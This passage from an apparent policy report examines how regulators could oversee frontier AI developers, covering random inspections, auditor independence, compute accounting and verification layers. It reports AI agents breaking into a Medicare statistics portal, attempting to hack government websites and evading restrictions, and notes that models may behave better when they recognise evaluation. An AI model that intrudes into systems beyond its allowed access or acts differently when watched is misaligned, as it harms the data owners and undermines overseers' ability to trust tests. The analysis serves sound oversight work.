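Nuclear inspectors have moved from uniform rules towards scrutiny tailored more to each country. For decades, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) based its inspections mainly on the type and amount of nuclear material at each declared site, so it inspected the same kind of reactor in much the same way in any country under full safeguards. The agency therefore devoted much of its effort to countries with large civilian nuclear industries, such as Japan and Canada, even when nothing suggested that they wanted nuclear weapons.

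After the International Atomic Energy Agency missed Iraq's secret nuclear programme, it began to assess each country as a whole. Its analysts now ask how a particular country could obtain material for a weapon, for example by diverting fuel from a declared reactor or building a secret enrichment plant, and plan how to detect those steps. In countries where the agency had found no sign of undeclared material or activities, it could replace some routine visits with fewer, unpredictable ones.

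Some governments objected to this approach. Russia in particular complained that officials might treat countries unequally by relying on political judgements or on intelligence from rival governments. Two countries with similar reactors could receive different inspections without knowing why.

In 2014 the agency responded with a fuller explanation. It said it would rely on objective factors, including a country's nuclear facilities, the quality of its accounting for nuclear material, its cooperation with inspectors and the agency's past experience there. It said it would follow the same process for every country, even if that led to different inspections. Officials still have to judge what counts as good cooperation.

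An AI regulator could face similar complaints and perhaps lawsuits. It could reduce them by publishing the factors it uses, privately explaining its decisions to each developer, and allowing appeals. It should not reveal the exact formula or the inspection plan, because a developer could then work out which activities were least likely to be checked. Uniform rules are easier to defend in court, but they would give a developer with dozens of powerful internal agents the same scrutiny as one with a single modest model.

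### A random minimum for every tier

A regulator can limit the damage from putting a developer in the wrong scrutiny tier by giving every developer at least a minimum chance of random inspection, including small developers with clean records and apparently safe models.

Random inspections leave fewer inspections for targeting. Suppose a regulator can carry out ten inspections a year and moves two from targeted to random selection. If targeted inspections were three times as effective as random ones, as in the Gujarat model, the regulator would lose about 13% of the total effect. Moving four would lose about 27%. For AI, the loss could be smaller, because the regulator has less information to target with. Random visits would also catch some hidden breaches by developers with clean records, and show whether the lower tiers were safer.

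A low minimum inspection rate will not deter much by itself. If a developer has a 10% chance a year of a random inspection, and each inspection reveals a concealed breach half the time, the chance of detection is 5%. With a $100 million penalty, this deters only breaches worth less than about $5 million. If each inspection covers the previous five years as well as it covers the current one, a breach could be caught in any of five yearly draws. The chance of detection rises to about 23%, enough to deter breaches worth up to about $29 million. Random inspections should therefore be thorough and cover past years, even if this means doing fewer of them.

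The usual method needs some changes because there are so few frontier developers. If four developers each had an independent 10% chance of inspection, the regulator would inspect none of them in about two thirds of years. Drawing one of the four at random every year would be better, and would give each a 25% chance. A developer that has just been inspected should go back into the draw, since it could otherwise breach its obligations the following year with no risk of inspection. Where every large developer already has an annual audit, as in Illinois from 2028, the draw could decide which one receives a much longer investigation.

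The minimum should also cover developers just below the legal thresholds. A developer that declares 9 × 10^25 operations escapes most of the duties in all three states, and outsiders' estimates of how much computing it used may be badly wrong. None of the three laws provides for random checks on such declarations.

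## Who the reviewers are and who pays them

Random inspections don't deter breaches if the inspector would rather not find any. In most industries that use outside auditors, the company under review chooses and pays its auditor, which gives the auditor a reason to overlook faults.

### How an auditor comes to under-report without a bribe

Suppose an auditor earns $300,000 a year in profit from reviewing a developer. As long as the auditor's reports are favourable, the developer has a 90% chance of rehiring it each year, so a renewed contract is worth about $3 million in future profit ($300,000 divided by 0.1). One year, the auditor finds a fault that it could call either a breach or an area for improvement. If calling it a breach cuts the chance of renewal from 90% to 60%, being candid costs the auditor $900,000 on average.

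The auditor also takes a risk if it plays down a breach, because somebody may later expose it. If exposure would cost it $10 million in damages and lost clients, it is better off financially reporting the breach only when the chance of exposure is above 9%. Few AI audits get a second look, so the real chance may well be lower. If the developer had no say over renewal, the auditor would lose nothing by reporting the breach, and even a small chance of exposure would make reporting worthwhile.

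A developer that chooses its own auditor can get a lenient report without anyone lying. Suppose ten auditors sincerely differ in how strict they are, and the developer hires the most lenient. The report will be lenient even though its author believes it, and the other nine will see that leniency won the contract. Competition on price has a similar effect, because an auditor that tests less can charge less. The psychologist Max Bazerman and colleagues have argued that auditors who are deeply involved in a client's interests find it psychologically impossible to stay impartial.

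*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites a study by Strobl and Xia that compared two agencies' credit ratings of the same companies. The companies paid one agency, and investors paid the other. The ratings differed more where the company-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake.

### The Gujarat auditor experiment

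Since 1996, Gujarat has required many of its more polluting plants to hire an outside auditor. The auditor visits in three seasons, measures the pollution, and sends a report to the plant and the state's pollution regulator.

The system had several formal safeguards. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years, no audit firm could serve the same plant for more than three years in a row, and an auditor that filed a false report could lose its certificate. But plants paid an average of about $480 for an audit, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost roughly $800. Duflo and colleagues concluded that auditors often skipped some of the measurements.

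The researchers worked with the regulator to test a different arrangement on 473 plants over two years. They randomly chose about half of the plants, assigned each one an auditor at random, and paid the auditor a flat fee of about $900 from a central pool. Engineers from independent colleges repeated 20% of these auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning. In the second year, an auditor's pay also depended on how closely its readings matched the engineers'. The most accurate half of the auditors received $1,050 per audit and the least accurate quarter received $700.

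The other plants kept choosing and paying their own auditors. Near the end of the second year, the engineers repeated readings at a sample of these plants too, without warning the auditors.

| | Plant chose and paid the auditor | Random assignment, central pay and repeat checks |
|---|---|---|
| Readings that auditors falsely reported as within the legal limit | 29% | About 5% |
| Soot and dust readings that auditors put just below the limit | 73% | 39% |
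| Soot and dust readings just below the limit when engineers measured | 19% | 14% |

Under the usual arrangement, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the limit for soot and dust, but the engineers found that 59% exceeded it. The auditors most often reported readings between 75% and 100% of the limit, which were low enough to comply but not so low as to look suspicious.

In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both arrangements at once. These firms reported more pollution at plants assigned to them than at plants that had hired them, so the improvement did not come from hiring better auditors.

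The plants with assigned auditors responded by polluting less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than that of the other plants (a standard deviation measures how widely readings usually vary). Part of this estimate depends on a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group, and capping the most extreme readings reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14.

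Almost all of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. This is probably because the regulator saved its harshest penalties for extreme cases. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in over 70% of cases where it found pollution above ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of cases where pollution was less than 50% over the limit. A truthful report changed a plant's behaviour only when the plant expected the regulator to act on it.

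The experiment cannot show which part of the package mattered most, because Duflo and colleagues introduced most of it together. Reported pollution jumped when accuracy bonuses began in the second year, which suggests that the bonuses helped. The parts also depend on one another. An assigned auditor could collect the higher fee and invent the readings if nobody rechecked them, and auditors would still profit from a reputation for leniency if they were not assigned at random.

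In a typical year, about 30% of the plants filed no audit, and assigning the auditors did not significantly change that. The trial was also too short to show whether auditors would eventually collude with the engineers who checked them.

### Who selects, pays and dismisses AI reviewers

Most reviewers of AI developers work on terms closer to Gujarat's old system than to the trial.

| Arrangement | Who selects the reviewer | Who pays | Who can end the engagement | Who sees the unredacted report |
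|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat, usual system | Plant | Plant | Plant | Plant and regulator |
| Gujarat, trial | Random draw | Central pool | Not the plant | Plant and regulator |
| White House accord | Developer | Developer | Developer | Developer's board |
| METR's reviews | Developer and METR, by agreement | Mostly donors, though developers supply model access | Either side | Developer and METR |
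| Britain's AI Security Institute | Government, with the developer's consent | Taxpayers | Either side | Government |
| EU AI Act investigation | Commission | Commission | Commission | Commission |
| Illinois audit | Developer | Developer | Developer, which must then hire another auditor | Developer and auditor |
| Assure Act (proposed) | State of California | Open | Open | Open |

Under the White House accord, companies hire their own auditors, which was the main weakness of Gujarat's old system. Gujarat's auditors at least sent their reports to a regulator that could close a plant, whereas the accord's auditors report to the company's board. Rugaber and colleagues report that Trump suggested about ten people would "watch over the whole enterprise", but the accord's four steps don't give any such group the right to choose an auditor or read a report.

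Illinois's limits on auditors' fees and financial interests do not stop a developer from replacing a strict auditor with a lenient one the following year. The state will also find it hard to tell whether an auditor has softened its findings, because it receives only the redacted report. The simplest improvement would be to send the state the full report in confidence.

For a nonprofit evaluator such as METR, access can have the same effect as a fee. METR doesn't need Anthropic's money to survive, but it would have much less to study if developers stopped giving it access, and they could leave its group pilot without telling the public. METR has still criticised Anthropic's risk reports by name, so dependence on access doesn't always keep an evaluator from criticising a developer. It may have more effect on which questions the evaluator asks and how hard it pushes after a refusal.

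Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, does not have to win contracts, but it relies largely on developers' voluntary cooperation to see models before release. A developer could therefore respond to an awkward finding by offering less access next time. A government may also want good relations with a company that is about to build a data centre in its country. The European Commission is in a stronger position because it can demand access and appoint the experts itself.

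Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asked who audits the AI auditors. Desai's company sells AI audits, so it has a commercial interest in the answer. California has begun to answer the question with two auditing laws that Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2026. One sets criteria for independent verification organisations. The other allows only auditors on a state registry to carry out "covered" audits from January 2029, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). OpenAI supported both laws. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, objected that California was creating its own standards while national and international ones were still being developed.

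A registry keeps out unqualified auditors and lets the state punish dishonest ones by removing them. Gujarat also certified its auditors, but they still reported false readings. Certification does little if the state rarely checks the auditors' work. California's laws define a covered audit as one needed to comply with state law, so they apparently would not apply to the White House accord's auditors.

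### California's Assure Act

A new bill would take the choice of reviewer away from developers. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026) describes Assembly Bill 1, introduced on 7 December 2026 to strengthen Senate Bill 53. The state would assign embedded evaluators to every "large frontier developer", which the bill redefines as a company that spends over $100 million a year on frontier research and development. The new definition would also cover well-funded laboratories that have no revenue.

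The bill would require all frontier developers to assess catastrophic risk before using a model internally, as well as before release. They would also have to report serious incidents within 24 hours, or within an hour if lives were in imminent danger. The bill widens the definition of an incident to include the recent cases in which developers lost control of their models. Bauer-Kahan argues that it is unclear whether the current law required OpenAI to report the Hugging Face break-in.

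In response to the evaluators' findings, the Office of Emergency Services could order a developer to suspend a model's training, use or release, according to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026). The Gujarat results suggest that such a power matters as much as the evaluators' independence, since most plants did not clean up when the regulator was unlikely to punish them.

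Bauer-Kahan's summary leaves open who would pay the evaluators. A developer that negotiated its evaluator's fee could reward leniency, even though the state had assigned the evaluator. If the money came from the state's general budget, legislators could quietly weaken the scheme by cutting its funding. A fixed charge on all large developers, paid into a common fund, would avoid both problems.

What the evaluators report would also depend on how long they stay with one developer, whether the developer can ask for a replacement, and whether the state receives their unredacted findings. A developer should be able to object to an evaluator who is about to join a rival. But if it could reject evaluators without giving a reason, it could keep rejecting them until it got a lenient one.

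The bill has influential supporters. Mowshowitz (2026), in *RTFB*, lists the state's Attorney General as a sponsor and the Speaker of the Assembly as a co-author. The bill also follows recommendations Newsom released in November for independent testing throughout a model's training, development and deployment. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

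Congress could still block it. A bipartisan draft called the Great American AI Act would override state laws on the development of AI models for three years, according to Newsweek, though nobody had formally introduced it by early December.

### Inspectors under arms control treaties

Governments that sign arms control treaties face a harder version of the same problem, because no state will trust an inspector that the other side picked and paid. *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, examines 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015. It sorts the inspectors into three kinds: the parties' own inspectors, new organisations that the treaties create, and existing organisations that take on the work.

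Treaties between two states used the parties' own inspectors 95% of the time. Under a 1987 treaty on nuclear missiles, for example, thirty American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory for thirteen years and watched every truck that left, and Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. Treaties among many states used a new or existing organisation 47% of the time, compared with 5% for treaties between two states.

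Andersson Sundén and colleagues give two reasons for the difference. Two states can inspect each other, but hundreds would struggle to coordinate inspections. A neutral body's findings are also harder to dismiss as politically motivated. Their figures show which inspectors governments chose but don't measure which ones caught the most violations.

Trump told reporters that the companies in the White House accord were "going to be policing each other", as Scribner, Mills and Curi reported in *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (2026). None of the accord's four steps lets one company inspect another. Unlike a hired auditor, a company inspecting its rivals would have a strong motive to find faults. But it would also have a motive to exaggerate them, or to go easy on a rival that would soon inspect it in return.

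States are often reluctant to accuse one another, even when a treaty lets them. For example, the Chemical Weapons Convention allows any member to demand a short-notice inspection of another, but no member did so in the convention's first 25 years. Andersson Sundén and colleagues note that states have not demanded special inspections when the suspected violator had a powerful ally.

They propose that unusual patterns of computing should automatically trigger an AI inspection, so that no government has to make the accusation. A national regulator could use the same idea. For example, the law could require an investigation whenever a developer refused two requests from its evaluator. The evaluator would then not have to decide whether the refusals were worth a public dispute, and the developer would have less reason to blame the evaluator.

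One proposal for a global AI treaty recommends creating a new organisation instead of giving the International Atomic Energy Agency extra duties. Staffing it would be difficult. The proposal puts the pay of nuclear and chemical weapons inspectors at $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at frontier AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. The comparison is rough and does not come from the treaty data, but a developer could offer a good inspector several times their salary, and an inspector hoping for such an offer might be reluctant to antagonise developers.

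### The case for company-paid review

The main argument for letting developers choose their reviewers is that developers know who is competent. Few people understand how a frontier developer trains and monitors its models, and an official who picked an auditor at random might pick one who missed everything important. A regulator could reduce that risk by assigning reviewers from a list of teams that had shown they could do the work. This doesn't require a new workforce. The audit firms in Gujarat were the same ones that plants had been hiring.

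Choosing auditors at random offers less protection when only a handful of teams are qualified, because a developer could stay on friendly terms with all of them. Regulators would then have to rely more on repeat checks, which are harder to design for AI than for pollution. Two engineers who sample the same chimney should get similar numbers, but two competent reviewers might reasonably disagree about whether a monitoring system is adequate. A second team could start with questions that have clear answers, such as whether a required test took place or how many alarms staff ignored. A regulator could also plant a test breach to see whether the auditor reports it.

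Companies can also hire reviewers quickly, while a government department might take months to agree a contract. A regulator could avoid most of this delay by arranging contracts and security clearances before it knows which team will go where.

A better argument for letting developers choose their reviewers is that employees may speak more freely to someone their company invited than to someone the state sent. This helps with faults that the developer wants to fix, but managers who are hiding a breach can invite a reviewer who is unlikely to find it. A developer could have both an adviser it hires to look for faults and an assigned auditor who decides whether it has met its obligations.

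Supporters of company-paid review also argue that auditors have reputations to protect. An auditor caught approving a false report might never work again, and this threat should be strongest where a few well-known firms do most of the auditing. Duflo and colleagues accept that concentrated markets give auditors better incentives, but add that recent American history shows these incentives aren't enough without oversight. In 2000, the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned $52 million from the energy company Enron, over half of it for work other than auditing. Andersen was one of the world's five largest accounting firms and had a valuable reputation to lose, yet it approved accounts that hid much of Enron's debt. Both companies collapsed within two years.

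### Auditors on the company's own staff

Internal auditors are employees or contractors who check the company's controls and report to its board. The White House accord requires an internal audit team. The European Code of Practice requires signatories to assign responsibility for this kind of assurance but lets them decide who does the work.

In *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025), Gomez, Buick and colleagues argue that internal auditors can look more deeply and more often than most outsiders, because they are supposed to have unrestricted access. This is valuable when systems change quickly. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major models come out about every 110 days, so test results for one model may be three models out of date by the next annual audit. They expect findings about monitoring and access controls to last longer, and findings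 about who can approve or stop a release to last longest.

A developer that uses an in-house team exposes the fewest secrets to outsiders, but a fully outsourced team is more independent. Gomez and colleagues see advantages in a mixture, in which a chief auditor on the company's staff brings in outside specialists and decides how much sensitive material each one needs to see.

One objection to using internal auditors is that they depend on their employer for their whole income, not just for one contract. Reporting to the board helps if the board, rather than the chief executive, hires the chief auditor and sets their pay. It helps less if the founder controls the company. Mark Zuckerberg, for example, holds most of the voting power at Meta, so a director who backed an auditor against him could lose their seat.

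Internal audit is therefore better suited to finding breaches that senior management doesn't know about. If a team leader has skipped a required test, an internal auditor can discover it and tell the board. But if the directors already know and have decided to keep quiet, the auditor may have no one else to report to. Outside auditors could reduce this problem by reading the internal team's files, including drafts and abandoned investigations, and interviewing its members alone. A developer that wanted to hide a breach would then have to keep it from its own auditors or persuade them to leave no record.

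### Pooled fees, rotation, waiting periods and liability

With a pooled fee, developers pay for audits but don't choose the auditors. Suppose five large developers each need a yearly audit that costs $2 million, and the regulator spends another 20% on repeat checks. The regulator must then raise $12 million a year. If each developer pays a share in proportion to its research spending, none can cut its bill by finding a cheaper or friendlier auditor. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission recovers most of its budget from fees on the companies it regulates, and those companies do not choose their inspectors.

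The Gujarat trial did not test such a charge, because the researchers raised the money for the pool themselves. A pool also fails if companies can choose between regulators. The Office of Thrift Supervision, a former American bank regulator, was funded by fees from the banks it supervised. In 2007 Countrywide, a huge mortgage lender, switched to it from another regulator. Countrywide nearly failed within a year, and Congress abolished the office in 2010. California's new verification organisations could come under similar pressure if developers can choose between them.

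Rotating auditors limits how close they can get to one client. American law requires audit firms to replace the partner in charge of a public company's audit every five years. Three former chairmen of the US Securities and Exchange Commission wanted companies to change audit firms as well, but Congress did not require it.

Gujarat's three-year limit shows that rotating auditors isn't enough if the client still chooses the replacement, because a reputation for leniency helps an auditor win its next client. Frequent rotation also takes time away from evaluation. If an evaluator needs two months to learn a developer's systems, it would spend a sixth of a one-year assignment learning them. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year where auditors have a lot to learn. Replacing a third of the team each year would keep some experience while bringing in people who have no earlier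 findings to defend.

A waiting period stops reviewers from moving straight to a company they have reviewed. Suppose an evaluator earning $130,000 could earn $500,000 at the developer. A one-year wait would delay that raise but not remove it, so the evaluator may still want the developer to like them. A longer wait would weaken that motive but make evaluators harder to recruit. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons limits its inspectors to seven years, and Andersson Sundén and colleagues blame this limit for a loss of expertise. If inspectors had to leave after seven years and then wait two more before working in the industry, few good engineers would apply, though paying them during the wait would help.

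Liability makes an auditor pay if it misses or hides a breach through negligence. In the earlier example, the auditor had to face a 9% chance of losing $10 million before honesty was more profitable. If a regulator rechecked 20% of audits and rechecks exposed softened findings half the time, the chance would be 10%, which is just enough. If the loss were only $3 million, the chance would have to exceed 30%.

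The threat of heavy damages might lead auditors to refuse to work for the riskiest developers, or to write reports so full of qualifications that nobody could rely on them. A small nonprofit also can't pay $10 million, so the threat would mean little more to it than bankruptcy. Suspension from the state's registry would work better for such groups, provided the state suspended only auditors who concealed findings or reported tests they never did. An auditor who did careful work but was deceived by the developer should keep its place on the registry, because otherwise it would have a reason to keep quiet if it later discovered the deception.

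## Evidence the developer does not control

Even an honest, independent auditor can miss undeclared activity if all its evidence comes from the developer. Finding such activity takes evidence that someone else holds, such as an employee's testimony or a supplier's invoices, or evidence that the law can force the developer to produce.

### Staff who report a breach

How long a secret lasts depends largely on how many people know it and how willing each is to report it. Suppose ten employees know that their company skipped a required test, and each has a 5% chance of reporting it, independently of the others. The chance that at least one reports it is about 40%. If fear of dismissal halves each person's chance of reporting it, the overall chance falls to about 22%. If only two people know, each with the original 5% chance, the overall chance is about 10%.

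California's Senate Bill 53 protects employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not punish them for telling the Attorney General, a federal authority or certain people inside the company about a violation of the law or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also give these employees an anonymous way to raise concerns internally. The bill does not protect an engineer in another department who finds a deleted test result, though an older state law protects any employee who reports a suspected legal violation to the government or a manager. The European AI Act extends the EU's whistleblower protections to people who report breaches of the Act.

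Protection from dismissal may not be enough to persuade someone to risk their career. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the money it collects when their tips lead to large penalties. SB 53 offers no reward, and even 30% of a $1 million fine would be less than many engineers at frontier developers earn in a year.

A dispute at OpenAI shows how hard it can be for outsiders to judge whether a company has punished someone for speaking up. On 1 October 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety staff. Two of them, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, had worked on the company's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR's outside review of it. The third, Jasmine Wang, had helped lead OpenAI's work on safety cases, structured arguments that a system is safe.

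OpenAI said that an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information", and that its dismissals of three safety researchers "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). The company alleged a pattern of misconduct but did not disclose the specific reasons (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*).

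Researchers Korbak, Wang and Balesni gave their own account in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups. They denied leaking information to the press and said they did not believe they had dealt with outsiders beyond what their jobs required. Korbak said OpenAI had told him verbally, not in writing, that the problem was how he had communicated with METR. According to the letter, the company was still writing its policies for such investigations while this one was under way. Balesni had been working with other companies on keeping models' reasoning open to monitoring, and said he removed sensitive details before sharing material. Wang said the reason OpenAI gave her was that she had accessed an executive's email. She had received that access for recruiting, had asked IT to remove it, and had reported within minutes that she had accidentally opened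 a sensitive message.

Outsiders cannot tell which account is right. OpenAI has published no evidence, and the researchers have an interest in their version. But the effect on other staff depends on what those staff believe, and Korbak and colleagues wrote that people they used to work with had become afraid to speak. Such fear would also weaken outside reviews.

An employee who tells an outside reviewer more than the company approved may also have little legal protection, even when the company invited the reviewer in. SB 53 names the recipients whom staff may safely tell, and METR, as a private nonprofit, is not among them. The researchers asked OpenAI to set out clearly how staff may work with outside safety organisations. A legislature could go further by adding official evaluators to the protected recipients.

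### Victims and bystanders

People affected by an incident usually have no reason to hide it from the authorities, but they have to notice it first. On 19 June 2026, an OpenAI agent working on a question about medical spending broke into a web portal for statistics from Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. It retrieved public and non-public files. The agent was internal and lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models.

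Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses emails and text messages that a minister later released to parliament to reconstruct what happened after the breach. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident internally by 12 August, after searching back through billions of training and test runs. On 10 September, at least 29 days later, OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for the portal, at an address meant for tips from the public. The agency's staff did not see the message until the following afternoon. The Prime Minister's office heard about the breach nine days after OpenAI sent the email.

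The public learned of the breach when Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced it on 23 September. Xinhua's *OpenAI breach of Australian healthcare system unacceptable* (2026) reports that Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles called the delay unacceptable but the impact relatively minor, because the files contained aggregated statistics and no individual's medical data. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised and acknowledged that it should have handled its response better.

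Services Australia had almost twelve weeks to discover the intrusion itself, but it seems to have learned of it from OpenAI. OpenAI had apparently not noticed the intrusion either for up to eight of those weeks, and it then knew for the remaining weeks before telling the agency. A 15-day reporting deadline like California's would have expired two weeks before OpenAI sent its email, but California's narrow definition of an incident would probably not have covered the breach.

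Bystanders sometimes hold useful records as well. On the day of Albanese's announcement, Cable, Chiu and colleagues (2026) published *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net*, an analysis of public records from a web security service. They found signs of AI agents using the service to get around restrictions from 6 March at the latest, about two months before the earliest previously reported incidents. In May and June, the agents tried to hack three providers of public data, including an Australian government institute, apparently without success. The researchers linked two of the three attempts to a group of agents that OpenAI had already acknowledged as its own.

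A week later, *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) reported failed attempts against a US Department of Education site and Canada's national archive, based partly on records from a Portuguese web archive. *OpenAI software attempted to secretly scrape data from dozens of prominent websites* (Smalley, 2026) described a separate investigation by the digital forensics company Asymmetric Security, which found that OpenAI's agents had accessed data from 55 websites between March and September, though most of the data was public.

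None of these investigators needed OpenAI's permission or its logs. But they could see only the activity that passed through services whose records they had, and Cable and colleagues could not rule out successful attacks by other routes. Evidence from outside a company also shows little about what the company knew and when. For example, somebody had to get information from OpenAI to establish that it had recorded the Medicare breach by 12 August.

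### Documents and testimony that the law can compel

In October 2026, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer protection law, sent subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic. *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026) reports that each subpoena ran to 50 pages and asked for documents about security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies. On 26 October, the agency also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. An FTC spokesperson said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands, but did not name them.

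A company that answers this kind of subpoena must certify under oath that it has produced everything the agency required, so withholding an embarrassing file is much riskier than it would be in a voluntary review. Testimony adds another check because investigators can question two people separately and compare their answers with each other and with the documents.

The developer's staff and lawyers still search the files, so the result depends on what the investigators ask for. A demand for documents about "safety incidents" might not produce the records of an experiment that nobody had labelled an incident. Developers would find it harder to avoid producing a list of every training run above a certain size, and investigators could compare that list with the bills from the developer's cloud provider.

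The FTC can act only against unfair or deceptive conduct that harms consumers. That might include a false public claim about safety testing, but it might not include skipping a test of an internal model that no customer used.

Officials can choose which developers to compel evidence from. Curi noted that the agency had confirmed sending demands for testimony only to Anthropic, which had warned investors that it was likely to face disproportionate government scrutiny. If officials target companies they dislike, other developers may see a subpoena as a sign of political trouble rather than a consequence of a breach, which would make subpoenas a weaker deterrent. Requiring officials by law to send every large developer the same basic questions each year would reduce this problem.

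### Matching computing power to declared work

Training a large model can take thousands of specialised chips for months, and developers usually buy or rent those chips from other companies. Chipmakers' sales records, cloud companies' invoices and electricity meters can therefore show how much computing a developer had available. Compute accounting compares this total with the work the developer has declared.

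Suppose suppliers' records show that a developer had 100,000 chips for 90 days, or 216 million chip-hours. Its declared training runs, experiments and customer services account for 165 million, and repairs and idle time for another 15 million, which leaves 36 million unexplained. If each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, roughly the rate of Nvidia's H100 in training, the unexplained hours are enough for about 5 × 10^25 operations, five times the European Union's threshold for a model with systemic risk.

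A developer could hide a training run by claiming that chips were idle when they were working. Electricity use can help expose this, because a busy chip draws far more power than an idle one. If the developer says that a third of its chips stood idle in March, but the building's meter recorded nearly a full load all month, either the claim or the meter reading must be wrong. But power use alone can't show what the chips were doing, because a secret training run may use about as much electricity as a declared one.

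The totals also have to be precise. In this example, a 5% error would be 10.8 million chip-hours, enough for 1.6 × 10^25 operations, so a developer could hide a model above the European threshold within it. With twice as many chips, a developer could hide a run twice as large within the same percentage error.

The developer could also exaggerate how much computing its declared runs needed and use the difference for something else. A reviewer can test for this by repeating a short stretch of a declared run on separate chips and measuring how long it takes. But the reviewer needs the original files, and the developer could alter them before handing them over.

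Signed records let a verifier detect whether a developer has altered its training records. For example, the developer could save a snapshot of the model every hour during training and compute its hash, a short string of characters that serves as a fingerprint of the file. The developer signs the hash and sends it to the verifier, who can't learn anything useful about the model from it. Months later, the verifier picks some hours at random and asks to see those snapshots. If the developer has changed even one number in a snapshot, its hash will no longer match the one the developer sent. The verifier can also repeat the training from one snapshot to the next and check that the result matches the later snapshot. Since the developer can't predict which hours the verifier will pick, it risks getting caught if it fakes any large part of the record.

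A signature shows that a record has not changed since the developer signed it, but not that the record was true, so the verifier has to repeat some of the training. Repeating the training may not reproduce even an honest record exactly, because thousands of chips can add numbers in a slightly different order each time. The verifier must therefore allow for small differences, which a skilled cheat might exploit. A developer also won't sign snapshots of a run it has not declared, so the verifier needs a count of all the developer's computing as well as the signed records. In 2023, Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips store fingerprints of the models they train. Inspectors could then examine a random sample of chips, regardless of what the developer had declared.

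### Six layers of verification

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) examines how governments could check one another's compliance with rules on large-scale AI. It divides undeclared activity into two problems. The first is unexplained work in data centres that the verifier knows about, which compute accounting addresses. The second is a hidden data centre, or a large scattered collection of chips, which would be missing from the accounting total.

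They proposed six largely independent layers of verification. In principle, each layer, if fully developed, could verify compliance by itself.

| Layer | How it would work | Readiness in July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Security features inside AI chips | Chips log traces of their own activity for confidential analysis | Some features already common; secure versions need technical advances and perhaps new chips |
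| Network taps | Devices intercept data passing between chips and look for conflicts with declared work | Some versions could fit existing chips; the devices and analysis need development |
| Power meters and other sensors | Verifiers estimate total computing, compare it with declared work and rerun samples | Could fit existing chips; needs better models of power use and small trusted computing centres |
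| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations confidentially | Ready to set up; effectiveness unclear |
| Interviews | Verifiers question staff and look for inconsistencies | Simple, with precedents; depends on how well people lie |
| National intelligence | Agencies gather evidence through informants, hacking and intercepted communications | Already in use in other fields; hard for other countries to check |

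The three layers that rely on people could be used with relatively little preparation. Baker and colleagues thought a determined government could probably get around the three technical layers until research and testing had progressed substantially.

Checking a company should be easier than checking a hostile state. A regulator can ask a court to enforce its demands, and the company's landlord, power supplier and cloud provider have little reason to lie for it. Regulators could start making rough estimates of a company's compute use from invoices and electricity bills without any new technology. This would work much better for finding a large undeclared training run than a small one, and Baker and colleagues limited their scheme to projects that use thousands of chips for several months. A developer that used little compute to retrain an existing model for a dangerous purpose could stay below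 that scale.

Devices that record a company's computing could expose its models to theft, or give a government more control over the industry than the public would want. The proposal therefore recommends confidential analysis and approval by several parties before anyone uses a verification device to enforce a rule.

### Checking that the tested model is the one in use

Complete records of a training run do not show which model the developer later releases. One version may score well in an evaluation while the public uses another, as happened with Llama 4 Maverick.

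Volkswagen's diesel cars are the best-known example of a rigged test. Their software detected the conditions of a laboratory emissions test, partly from the position of the steering wheel, and switched the pollution controls fully on, but reduced them on the road. In 2014, researchers at West Virginia University, working for the nonprofit International Council on Clean Transportation, used portable instruments to measure cars' exhaust during ordinary driving. One Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the American limit for nitrogen oxides, and another 5 to 20 times. A BMW mostly stayed within the limit, which suggested that the road test was fair.

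For more than a year, Volkswagen blamed its cars' high emissions on technical problems. It admitted using software to cheat emissions tests in September 2015, after American regulators threatened not to approve its next models. The FTC then sued the company for advertising the cars as clean.

An AI developer could rig a test in a similar way by sending requests from known testers to a safer version of the model. A model may also behave better in a test without anyone planning it, because some models can recognise when someone is evaluating them. Monitors can run the equivalent of a road test by using ordinary customer accounts to make requests that look like normal work, then comparing the answers with those from the official test.

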